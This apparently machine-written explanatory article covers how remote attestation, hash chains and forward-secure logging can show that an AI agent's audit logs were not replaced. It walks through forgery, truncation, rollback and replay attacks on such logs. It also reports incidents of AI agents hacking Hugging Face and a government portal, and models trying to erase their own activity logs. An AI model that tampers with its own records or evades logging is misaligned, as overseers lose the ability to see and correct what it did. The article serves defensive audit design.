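# Remote attestation as proof that an AI agent's logs and databases have not been replaced

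## What is an agent's audit store, and what does it mean to replace it?

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a machine sends signed evidence of its hardware and software state to a distant party, which checks the evidence before relying on the machine. Companies use it to decide whether a laptop may join their network or a cloud server may receive a secret key. A newer use is checking the records of AI agents. An agent's actions are usually recorded in a log or database on a computer that someone else controls, and they may have reasons to replace the record. Attestation can help show which machine and software hold the record and, with some additions, whether it is still the same record and the newest version. The value of this evidence depends on what the record contains and who can access it.

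### What the store holds and who can write to it

An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by calling other software, for example to look up an order, query a database, send a message or issue a payment. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes companies whose agents chain many such calls, start sub-agents and take irreversible actions without a person continuously watching. It also notes that the same model can give different outputs on the same input. Rerunning an agent is therefore a poor way to find out what it did, so an auditor needs the record made at the time.

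The audit store is the log or database that holds this record. The simplest is a text file that gains one line per action. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry for a single tool call (a request from the agent to another program). The entry has a timestamp and an event number, and it links the call to the session, the plan the agent was following and the token that authorized the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other fields, including the instruction behind the call, the inputs and outputs, the policy rule that matched and the approval status. Links showing which information fed which later decision take the most resources to record, so many real logs probably lack them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to record the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

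A log this detailed is itself a target because it may contain customers' data and working credentials, so some tools store less. Halo-record, a small open-source package described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, logs a fingerprint and a redacted summary in place of a tool call's raw arguments.

The first party that can write to the store is the agent's own software, which needs that access to record entries. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a plain log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. Operating systems have long protected logs better, with strict permissions on log directories or a Linux setting that lets programs add to a file but not change its existing contents. These measures restrain ordinary programs, but an administrator can turn them off.

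The operator is the company that deploys the agent. The host's administrator, who may work for the operator or for a cloud provider, can replace any file, restore any backup and copy the whole disk. An intruder can do whichever of these things the break-in allows.

The auditor relies on the record and typically sees only what arrives over the network. In attestation, the machine that produces the evidence is called the attester, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. The verifier may be the auditor or a service working for the auditor.

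Even an unaltered entry may not show which agent acted. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

Suppose a company's agent approves refunds. By Wednesday the agent has written 10,000 log entries to one server, and entry 7,214 records an unauthorised payment. An auditor will review the log on Friday, and someone with administrator rights wants to show the auditor a log without that entry.

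### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one digit of a refund gives a completely different output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who kept the hash of a gigabyte of log can check later whether the log is still the same. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who alters the data can also compute a new hash to match.

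A digital signature adds the secret, a private key that the signer uses to produce a signature over particular data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. The check does not establish when the signing happened or whether the data are true, and it is reliable only if the private key stays secret. If the refund agent's signing key is in a file on the server, the administrator can sign a rewritten log as easily as the agent signed the old one. Security chips exist largely to keep such keys where an administrator cannot copy them.

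A Merkle tree puts many entries under one hash. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. With four entries, the computation runs as follows:

- hash each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄
- compute a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- compute root = H(a ‖ b)

To show that the third entry is in the log, the log's keeper sends the auditor the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of h₄ and a. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the root. For 10,000 entries the proof needs at most 14 hashes, less than half a kilobyte, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes and 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000. The auditor can check one payment without receiving the other 9,999 entries and the personal data in them.

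A hash chain is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hash of the newest entry serves the same purpose as the root of a tree. Either value is a log head, a short string that represents everything in the log up to that point.

All of this works only if the auditor already has reason to trust the log head. If the administrator supplies a root computed from a log without entry 7,214, every inclusion proof against that root will verify. The administrator could not produce a proof for the missing payment, but the auditor does not know to ask for one.

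### Hiding entry 7,214

The refund agent's log is a hash chain. The most direct way to falsify it is to delete the entry and recompute the hashes of the 2,786 entries that follow, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A careful forger would also add a harmless refund to keep the total at 10,000.

The administrator could also restore a backup taken at entry 7,000. This requires no forgery, because the backup is the real log as it stood some days earlier, and any signatures in it are still valid. But restoring it removes 3,000 entries, nearly all of them unrelated to any wrongdoing, and somebody might notice they are missing.

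The administrator could also leave the server alone and direct the auditor to another machine, whose log never held the payment. With agents, this is easier than it might sound. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that without some binding to hardware there is no way to enforce that an instance is unique.

Whichever method the administrator uses, the auditor receives an internally consistent store. The payment company's books still show the money leaving, and a diligent auditor would compare them with the store. But many agent actions, such as reading a file or rejecting a legitimate claim, leave no second record.

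The refund case also shows several other ways in which a record can mislead its reader:

| Attack | In the refund case | Who is placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | Someone changes the amount in entry 7,214 and leaves the rest alone | Anyone who can write to the file |
| Truncation | Someone cuts the log off after entry 7,213 | Anyone who can write to the file |
| Full replacement | A newly computed log, consistent in itself, takes the place of the old one | Anyone who can write to the file and, if entries carry signatures, use the signing key |
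| Rollback | The backup from entry 7,000 comes back as the current log | Anyone who can restore a backup or a disk snapshot |
| Split view | One auditor gets the log with the payment, another gets a log without it | Whoever answers the auditors' requests |
| Machine substitution | The auditor's connection ends at a different server | Whoever controls the host or its network address |
| Omission | The payment goes out and the agent never writes an entry for it | Whoever controls the agent's software at that moment |
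| False entry | Entry 7,214 shows a manager's approval that no manager gave | Whoever controls the agent's software at that moment |

Editing is the crudest method, and a hash chain alone detects it. Omission and false entries involve no tampering with the store, so an intact store can still hold a wrong account. To guard against false approvals, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine proposes that a separate policy layer make and record each authorisation decision, so that the approval field does not depend on the model's own reasoning. This helps if the policy layer is harder to take over than the agent, but not if one dishonest operator runs both.

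### The late intruder and the dishonest operator

Suppose an intruder breaks in on Thursday and finds a log of 10,000 genuine entries. On Wednesday evening, the defender sent a checkpoint (the log head and the number of entries) to a witness, a party outside the operator's control. The intruder can still destroy the log, but cannot make a different log that matches the checkpoint without breaking the hash function. In this case, the defender has to store checkpoints where the intruder cannot change them, and do so often, because entries written after the last checkpoint do not have this protection.

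*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* addresses this situation, in which an attacker compromises an agent and then erases the evidence. The paper reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

An operator who is dishonest from the first entry doesn't need to alter the log later. The operator chooses the software, which can skip entry 7,214 when the payment goes out, or keep two logs from the first day and show auditors the false one. Regular checkpoints would then preserve the false log. Any useful defence has to cover the moment when entries are written, through evidence about which software was running or through a second party that sees the actions themselves. Even good evidence about the agent's software would not stop such an operator from paying refunds through another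 program that keeps no log.

The refund administrator falls somewhere between the two. As with the late intruder, the log was accurate up to Wednesday. But the administrator also holds the backups, perhaps the keys and the machine itself, and answers when the auditor calls. An agent can also stop writing reliable records mid-session. Otsuka and colleagues stress that injected instructions or stolen credentials can cause this without changing the underlying model.

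Someone who wants to rewrite an audit store often has time to do it before anyone asks to see it. The refund administrator has about two days. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but the agency responsible, Services Australia, wasn't notified until 10 September. Whoever controlled the relevant logs had twelve weeks in which they could have changed them before an outsider knew to ask for them.

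### Why it matters now

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), refers to the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, makes a weaker claim about completeness. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July that the investigators were "able to recover", and says they had retrieved "some of the agent logs".

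Those logs were on an outside sandbox, a machine for running code that belonged to neither company. The agent could run commands there with full administrator rights, so it could have rewritten the main record of its own attack. Neither account reports that it did, and the investigators could compare the actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The case is better evidence about missing records than about forged ones. A recovered fragment does not show how long the original was. If a count and a log head had been stored elsewhere, the investigators would have known whether entries up to that checkpoint were missing, and how many, but not what they said.

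OpenAI acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried to erase or modify their own activity logs during internal tests, but said they had not succeeded, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*.

The law has started to require logs. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. Article 19 requires providers, the firms that supply the systems, to keep the logs they control. Article 26(6)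 puts a similar duty on deployers, the firms that use the systems, for at least six months. The firm required to keep a log is therefore often the one best placed to replace it.

Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. It does not mention hashes, signatures or any other means by which an outsider could detect an alteration, though falsifying a log might well break other rules. A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act in any case.

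The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new timetable covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. The amendment's official text on EUR-Lex does not change the wording of these articles, but it allows some requirements, possibly including those in Articles 12 and 19, to be limited where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

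Pressure for tamper evidence comes from elsewhere for now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the task to deployers but has no legal force. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Help Net Security that a private standard called AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logs of running agents, and that insurers have begun asking about such logs. He plans to fund his project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a financial interest in the demand he describes.

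## Why does a hash chain accept a log rewritten from the start?

Checking a hash chain takes only the log and a public hash function. Anyone who can run the check can also build a different log that passes it, so the refund administrator can remove entry 7,214 without leaving a broken link.

### A forgery in three entries

Write mᵢ for the content of entry i and hᵢ for its hash. Each hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

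hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

The chain needs a fixed starting value, h₀. SafeClaw, an open-source tool that allows or blocks each action an agent attempts, uses a string of 64 zeros (*Building Tamper-Proof Logs for AI Agents*). To check the log, the auditor starts from h₀, recomputes every hash in order and compares each with the stored one.

SHA-256 hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The log starts from h₀ = 0 and holds refunds of $40, $900 and $25.

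| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the forgery | Hash after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 040 | 40 | 040 |
| 2 | 900 | 140 | 90 | 330 |
| 3 | 25 | 365 | 25 | 255 |

Suppose someone changes only the second refund, from 900 to 90. The auditor computes 31 × 40 + 90 = 1,330 and keeps 330, but the stored hash is 140, so the check fails at entry 2.

The forger then replaces 140 with 330. Entry 2 now passes, but for entry 3 the auditor computes 31 × 330 + 25 = 10,255 and keeps 255, while the log still has 365. The forger replaces 365 with 255, and now every entry passes. The log head has changed from 365 to 255, but only someone who knew the old head can notice.

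With the toy hash, the forger could bring the head back to 365 by changing the third refund to 135. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, so a real forger ends up with a new head and has to hope that nobody kept the old one.

### Recomputing 2,786 hashes

Deleting entry 7,214 means recomputing the 2,786 hashes after it. According to SafeClaw's documentation, hashing a typical entry takes microseconds. At five microseconds each, recomputing the hashes takes about 14 milliseconds. A complete write to the log takes less than a millisecond, according to the same documentation, so rewriting those entries with the ordinary logging software would take under three seconds.

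Making the content plausible probably takes longer. The administrator has to renumber the later entries, or give the substitute refund a timestamp between those of its neighbours. If a later entry mentions the payment or includes it in a running total, the administrator has to change that entry too. None of this is cryptographic work, and two days is plenty of time for it.

SafeClaw's developers compare the chain to a blockchain, but a local log lacks the two protections that make a blockchain such as Bitcoin hard to rewrite. Adding a Bitcoin block requires a lot of computation, and thousands of independent computers hold copies of the chain and would reject a replacement block made without that computation. A hash chain on one server links its entries in the same way, but the server's administrator can easily recompute the links.

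### The chain needs a head the auditor already trusts

A hash chain can prove that a log matches a particular head, but it proves what the log originally contained only to someone who already holds a trustworthy head.

Suppose the auditor wrote down the real head on Wednesday, and on Friday receives a log of 10,000 entries that hashes to the same value. The last hash covers entry 10,000 and the hash before it. If either differed from the original, two different inputs would have the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two such inputs. So both are genuine, and the same reasoning applies to entry 9,999 and so on back to the first entry. If the auditor instead gets the head from the administrator on Friday, the same reasoning shows only that the administrator supplied a log and a head that match.

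The argument also holds only if two different entries never become the same string before hashing. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a proposed file format for agent logs, originally joined the fields of an entry with colons. An action type of "refund:eu" with a tool called "pay" would then give the same string as an action type of "refund" with a tool called "eu:pay", so a forger could swap them without changing any hash. Stone corrected this by replacing the encoding in April 2026.

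A trusted head protects only the entries up to the one it came from. One remedy in SafeClaw's documentation is to record the hash of the first entry somewhere else, which would catch a forger who replaced that entry. But the refund administrator leaves the first 7,213 entries alone, so the recorded hash would still match. The developers also suggest recording the head at regular intervals, which would catch the forgery if one of those heads came from entry 7,214 or later.

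### Why a signing key on the host doesn't help

The agent could sign each entry as it writes it, or sign the newest head every few minutes. But it has to sign at any hour without a person typing a password, so the key, or whatever unlocks it, is usually on the same host. The administrator can copy it from the disk, or from memory while the agent is running. The administrator can also choose any date inside the signed data, so the auditor cannot tell a signature made on Thursday night from one made on Wednesday.

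AIVS, for example, keeps its private key in a file that only the owner's account can read or write, but the root administrator of a Linux server can read it too. The administrator may not need that key, because each AIVS bundle (the archive that holds a session's log and signature) carries its own public key. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the format ties that public key to a particular agent or company. The administrator can therefore generate a new pair of keys, sign the false log and enclose the new public key. An auditor who already had the real public key would notice the switch, but would not detect a forgery signed with the original private key.

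Signing is still useful because it stops someone who can write to the log but cannot reach the key, such as an employee with access only to the storage where the company archives old logs. But an administrator who cannot copy a key out of a security chip may still be able to have the chip sign a false head.

### Forward integrity: a new key for every entry

Cryptographers partly solve the problem of a stolen key by changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. Someone who takes over the machine gets the current key but none of the earlier ones, so they cannot convincingly alter earlier entries. This property is called forward integrity. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, whose work on it dates from 1997, with first defining it for audit logs.

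Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined the idea with a hash chain, and many later systems build on their design. Their journal version is *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). One possible use they listed was "mobile computing agents" running under a malicious adversary's control, long before anyone built agents around language models.

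The design uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from some data and a secret key. Unlike a signature, a MAC uses the same key for making and checking a tag. Leaving out the encryption that also keeps old entries private, the procedure is:

1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a first key, A₀. The opening entry, number 0, uses this key.
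2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the chain: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ).
3. It computes a tag over the new hash, zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ), and stores the tag with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ), and overwrites Aᵢ.

The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

Suppose an intruder breaks into the refund server on Thursday, after entry 10,000. The only key in memory is the one for entry 10,001. Removing entry 7,214 would change every hash from that position on, so the intruder would need to make new tags for all of them, starting with key 7,214. Recovering that key would mean reversing the hash function 2,787 times, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it even once. The scheme therefore stops an intruder from forging entries written before the break-in, and it needs no special hardware.

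If the intruder breaks in during the short time after the machine has written an entry but before it has erased that entry's key, the intruder can forge that entry too.

### Old keys, backups and the operator

The scheme depends on the machine destroying its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey assume that it can, and that no other copies of the keys exist in normal operation. Servers today often copy their own state into backups, disk snapshots and saved virtual machine images.

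This is a serious problem in the refund case because the administrator has a backup from entry 7,000. If the backup includes the key for entry 7,001, the administrator can hash it repeatedly, as the logging software did, to get the key for entry 7,214 and all the keys after it. With these, the administrator can produce a false log in which every tag is correct. So a company using forward integrity has to back up the log without the current key.

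An operator who was dishonest from the start doesn't need a backup to rewrite the log. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme allows either machine to generate the initial key, A₀, so whoever controls the logging machine at that moment can copy the key before the first entry and recreate the whole log later. The auditor cannot see whether the software erased its keys, but evidence of which software was running would let the auditor check that the approved program does erase them.

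The trusted machine also has A₀, and the same key that checks a tag can forge one. If the operator also runs the trusted machine, for example as the company's own security server, forward integrity gives an outside auditor almost no protection from the operator. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from checking it. The company can give any auditor the public keys needed to check the log, and these keys cannot produce new entries. But an operator who kept the first private key could still rewrite the log from the start.

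### A valid last tag can hide a forged entry

An auditor who checks too little can be fooled even when the old keys are gone. Schneier and Kelsey describe a procedure in which an auditor reads the log while it is still on the logging machine, checks the chain of hashes, and sends only the last hash and its tag to the trusted machine. They reason that a correct tag on the last hash authenticates every earlier entry, because the hash depends on all of them.

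Ma and Tsudik found an attack that this procedure does not detect. Thursday's intruder alters entry 7,214, recomputes the hashes up to entry 10,000 and leaves the old tags in place, though they are now wrong. The intruder also has the key for entry 10,001 and uses it to add an ordinary-looking refund with a correct tag. The chain is consistent and the last tag is valid, so the auditor accepts the log.

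Checking every tag exposes the forgery at entry 7,214, but in this scheme only the trusted machine can do that, and only once it has the full log. Ma and Tsudik call this problem delayed detection, because the trusted machine would eventually catch the change but the auditor may already have acted on the false log. The refund auditor could avoid it by sending all the hashes and tags on Friday, which for 10,000 entries total well under a megabyte.

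### Cutting off the end

An intruder can truncate the log without forging any tags. If the intruder deletes everything after entry 7,213, all the remaining hashes and tags are genuine. Ma and Tsudik point out that the schemes of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and Holt all fail to stop this, because the trusted machine cannot determine how many entries there should be. It could calculate the number if the logging machine wrote entries at a fixed rate, but most systems log events when they happen.

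Truncation works poorly in the refund case. It removes 2,787 entries, and the intruder cannot extend the log past entry 7,213 because key 7,214 no longer exists on the machine. To the auditor, the agent would appear to have stopped work days ago. Truncation is more useful to an intruder who wants to remove only the last few minutes, where the traces of the break-in are likely to be. A log that ends ten minutes early looks much like the log of an agent that was idle or crashed.

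Schneier and Kelsey dealt with finished logs. When logging ends, the machine writes a closing entry and destroys its last key. An intruder who arrives later can cut the log short but cannot write a new closing entry at the earlier point, so the auditor would notice that the closing entry was missing. This works for an agent that handles one task and stops. The refund agent's log is still open on Wednesday, so the auditor would not expect it to have a closing entry.

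Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the tags into a single running tag. Each new entry updates it, and the machine erases the previous version. To pass off the first 7,213 entries as the whole log, the intruder would need the running tag as it stood at entry 7,213, which no longer exists on the machine. But an auditor who wants to check one payment has to process the whole log, and a failed check does not reveal which entry is wrong. Keeping the separate tags as well would solve both problems, but in the basic scheme anyone could then combine the first 7,213 of them into a valid running tag. Ma and Tsudik had to extend the scheme to prevent that. Their method also doesn't stop the intruder from using the backup from entry 7,000, which contains the genuine running tag from that point.

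Schneier and Kelsey noted that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. They also regarded their scheme as interesting only where the logging machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because with such a connection it can simply send each entry there as it writes it. A refund server in 2026 is normally online all day, so by their test its owner should first consider sending the entries, or at least the heads, to someone else.

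### What recent agent-log formats concede

Some developers of logs for AI agents openly state the limits of the hash chain, though not always consistently. SafeClaw's documentation lists two attacks its check will miss: adding false entries at the end, and "complete chain replacement" with a fabricated, internally consistent log. The recommended defence against both is to record hashes from the chain independently.

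The same page later says that a valid chain with no gaps "proves that no entries were deleted". This contradicts its warning about complete replacement. It is also wrong about truncation, which the page's list of missed attacks omits. The published procedure checks only the entries it receives, so it would report a valid chain if given just the first 7,213 entries of the refund log.

Stone submitted AIVS to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF lists Stone's first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission with no intended status as a published standard. An April revision added a warning about what Stone calls origin integrity. An agent that controls its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, so a bundle is "only as trustworthy as the logging infrastructure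 that produces" it. The September version still lists completeness among the things AIVS proves.

AIVS's hashes also leave out each action's inputs, outputs and any error message, a weakness that a hash chain need not have. They cover the entry number, session, type of action, tool name, running cost, timestamp and previous hash. Stone left the other fields out so that software can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But the inputs would normally include the amount and recipient of a refund, so someone could change the payment in entry 7,214 from $900 to $90 and every hash and signature would still verify. Including a hash of the full inputs in each chained entry would prevent this, and software could still shorten the readable copy.

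Every AIVS bundle also contains a small program for checking it, so the recipient needs no other software. But the party whose log is in question supplies this program, and a forger could include one that always reports success. Stone offers a separate copy of the checker, mainly for companies that forbid staff to run enclosed scripts, but any auditor has good reason to use it.

When more is at stake, Stone recommends isolating the logger from the agent in a separate trusted process, a hardware security module or a third-party logging service. A separate process on the refund server would make it harder for a misbehaving agent to falsify its log. But the administrator controls both processes, so the auditor would still need evidence of what the server was running.

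## What does remote attestation prove, and how is it checked?

Evidence of what a server is running is trustworthy only if it comes from something the server's administrator cannot alter. Remote attestation uses a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, that holds a signing key the administrator cannot copy. The signed evidence can show which hardware produced it, which software that hardware recorded and, if the verifier checks properly, that the evidence is recent.

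### The roles in an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the parties to an attestation. The IETF published their document as RFC 9334. In the refund case, the attester is the refund server. The verifier issues a result, and the auditor, or "relying party", uses it to decide how far to trust the server. Two other parties supply information that the verifier needs:

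- The endorser is usually the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the chip protects its keys and measures correctly.
- The reference value provider supplies reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. This could be the developer of the logging software.

One party can hold several roles, which can make an audit unreliable. If the refund company runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, it can approve a logging program that skips certain payments, and the auditor will still get a favourable result. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the reference values, or the rules for applying them, compromises the whole process. The auditor should therefore choose the verifier and get the reference values from someone the administrator does not control.

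The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the auditor. In the "background-check" model, the server gives the evidence to the auditor, who forwards it to the verifier. The passport model is convenient when many parties want to check the same server. But the server can keep an old result and show it later, so the auditor has to check the age of both the result and the evidence.

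### Measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an emulation of one, that stores keys and measurements and signs statements about them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the specification. The latest version in its *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026.

A TPM relies on the computer's software to send it measurements, usually hashes of programs, because it does not inspect the computer itself. In measured boot, each program measures the next one before starting it. The firmware, which runs when the machine is switched on, hashes the bootloader, sends the hash to the TPM and then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.

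Measured boot records what starts but doesn't block anything. A separate mechanism, verified boot (often called Secure Boot), checks signatures and normally halts the machine if one is invalid. Systems can combine the two, as Windows does (Lacko and Švenda, 2026, *TPMSpy*).

The TPM keeps the measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). It has 24 of them, with numbers 0 to 7 reserved for the platform and 8 to 15 for the operating system and its services. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend a register, which means hashing new data into it:

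PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

This is the same construction as the refund log's hash chain, but the current head is inside the TPM, where the administrator cannot overwrite it.

Suppose the register uses the toy hash from the log example (multiply by 31, add, keep the last three digits) and starts at 000. The approved bootloader's measurement is 214 and the approved kernel's is 507.

| Measurements, in order | PCR after the first step | PCR after the second step |
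|---|---|---|
| Approved bootloader (214), approved kernel (507) | 214 | 141 |
| Approved kernel (507), approved bootloader (214) | 507 | 931 |
| Altered bootloader (215), approved kernel (507) | 215 | 172 |

The first two rows contain the same measurements in a different order and end with different values, so a PCR's value depends on the order of the measurements as well as their contents.

The third row shows why a malicious program is hard to conceal. The firmware measured the altered bootloader before starting it, so the register already holds 215 when the bootloader begins to run. The bootloader can still send the approved kernel's measurement and start a different kernel. But to bring the register to the approved value of 141, it has to send a value that offsets its own measurement. With the toy hash, 476 works, because 31 × 215 + 476 = 7,141. With SHA-256, there is no practical way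 to find such a value.

Restarting the machine returns the register to its starting value, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again. The protection fails if an attacker can reset the TPM without restarting the machine, which researchers have done on some hardware.

The argument also depends on the first piece of code being trustworthy, because no earlier program measured it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust". It produces no evidence about itself, so the verifier has to rely on an endorser to vouch for it.

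### What a TPM quote contains

Each TPM has an endorsement key that identifies the chip. The private half stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the public half. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, explains that the TPM cannot use this key to sign evidence about its registers. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for that, and the verifier must confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM.

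The verifier can use an encrypted challenge to connect a new attestation key to the manufacturer's certificate. It encrypts a secret that the TPM will release only if the TPM holds both the endorsement key and the attestation key that the verifier named. The server confirms the connection by returning the right secret.

The attestation key is also restricted, which means the TPM will use it to sign statements the TPM generated, but not outside data made to look like them. The refund administrator can therefore request signed evidence at any time but cannot choose the register values in it.

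A quote is a TPM's signed statement of selected register values together with data supplied by the requester. It contains:

- a list of the selected PCRs and a digest, which is a hash of their values joined together
- data from the requester, usually a nonce (a fresh random number from the verifier)
- the TPM's clock and restart information
- the version of the TPM's own firmware

The signature covers all of these, so nobody can copy the nonce from one quote into another.

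wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a manual page for a TPM software library, lists four fields in the clock information: "clock", "resetCount", "restartCount" and "safe". The clock counts time while the TPM has power and does not give a calendar date. The reset count goes up when the machine reboots, and the restart count goes up after lesser interruptions such as waking from sleep. The "safe" field indicates whether the clock might have gone backwards, for example after a sudden loss of power.

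If the auditor has a quote from Wednesday, a higher reset count on Friday shows that the server rebooted in between. Someone may have started another operating system to change the disk, but an ordinary software update also reboots the server.

### Evidence from a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor isolated from the machine's operating system and administrator. Intel SGX isolates a program, or part of one, in a region called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so existing software usually needs few changes to run in one.

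In all three, the processor computes a measurement of the code and data loaded into the protected region. Code in that region can fill a 64-byte field in the evidence with its own data, such as a nonce. A signature covers the measurement and this field, and its certificates lead back to Intel or AMD. With TDX, the processor first makes a report that can be checked only on the same machine, and an SGX enclave on that machine then converts it into a signed quote that a remote verifier can check.

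The 64-byte field resembles the requester's data in a TPM quote, but the verifier can learn more from it about where the data came from. Any program on the server with permission to use the attestation key can request a TPM quote and supply the data. In a TEE, only software inside the protected region can fill the field in evidence that carries the region's measurement, so the verifier can trace a log head in that field to software inside the region.

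| | TPM | Intel SGX | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | The machine's boot chain and any later programs it measures | The code loaded into one enclave | The starting contents of one virtual machine |
| Who can fill the free field | Any program allowed to request a quote | The code in the enclave | Software in the virtual machine |
| Who vouches for the signing key | The TPM's manufacturer, or the cloud provider if the TPM is virtual | Intel | Intel or AMD |
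| Where the host's operating system stands | The evidence covers it, and the auditor has to trust it | Outside the enclave | Outside the virtual machine |

A TPM quote covers a lot of software, and the auditor has to judge all of it, because a flaw in the kernel could let the administrator interfere with even an approved logging program. SGX evidence covers much less code, and the processor keeps the host's kernel out of the enclave's memory, so the auditor doesn't need to know which kernel the host uses.

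Isolated virtual machines fall between these two. Their starting contents are often little more than virtual firmware, which then loads a kernel and ordinary programs. TDX also has four registers that software in the virtual machine can extend, much like PCRs. SEV-SNP's basic report has no such registers, so the measured firmware must check the next stage itself or record it somewhere else.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) combines wide and narrow evidence to attest a single client application. A TPM quote covers PCRs 0 to 10, from the firmware to the kernel and system services, and PCR 11, which holds measurements of a small measuring program and its libraries. The measuring program then hashes the application's code and combines the result with the verifier's nonce.

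The refund auditor needs something like this second stage, because two servers with the same PCR values could be running different logging programs if measurement stops at the kernel.

### Checking the certificates and the signature

Suppose the auditor's verifier sends a nonce to the refund server on Friday. The server returns a quote, certificates and an event log, which lists the measurements that produced the PCR values.

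The verifier first follows the certificates from the TPM's endorsement key up to a manufacturer's key that it already trusts, and confirms that none of them are revoked. The encrypted challenge links the endorsement key to the attestation key that signed the quote.

A valid certificate chain shows that a TPM is genuine, but the administrator may have a second server with its own genuine TPM. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The refund auditor must likewise record the real server's public key beforehand, because the administrator could otherwise substitute another machine. Once the verifier has stored that key, it can trust the key directly, without consulting the manufacturer's certificate each time.

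Next, the verifier uses the public attestation key to check the quote's signature. It should do this before relying on anything in the quote, because an attacker can write any value into unsigned data. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) tested this step on Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, with quotes from an emulated TPM. Veraison accepted an intact quote. When Sokolov changed one byte of the signed data, Veraison rejected it and reported that it could not verify the signature.

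### Checking that the evidence is fresh

A quote's signature stays valid after the server changes, so the refund administrator could save a genuine quote on Wednesday, install a dishonest logging program on Thursday and answer Friday's request with Wednesday's quote. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the nonce, a random number that the verifier generates for each request, as the defence against this kind of replay. Wednesday's quote cannot contain the nonce generated on Friday, so the verifier can detect the replay.

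This works only if the verifier compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent. Sokolov found that Veraison's code for a TPM format called "tpm-enacttrust" checked the signature and the PCR digest but not the nonce, so it accepted an old quote in a new session. The result also included the new session's nonce, so a reader could easily think Veraison had checked it.

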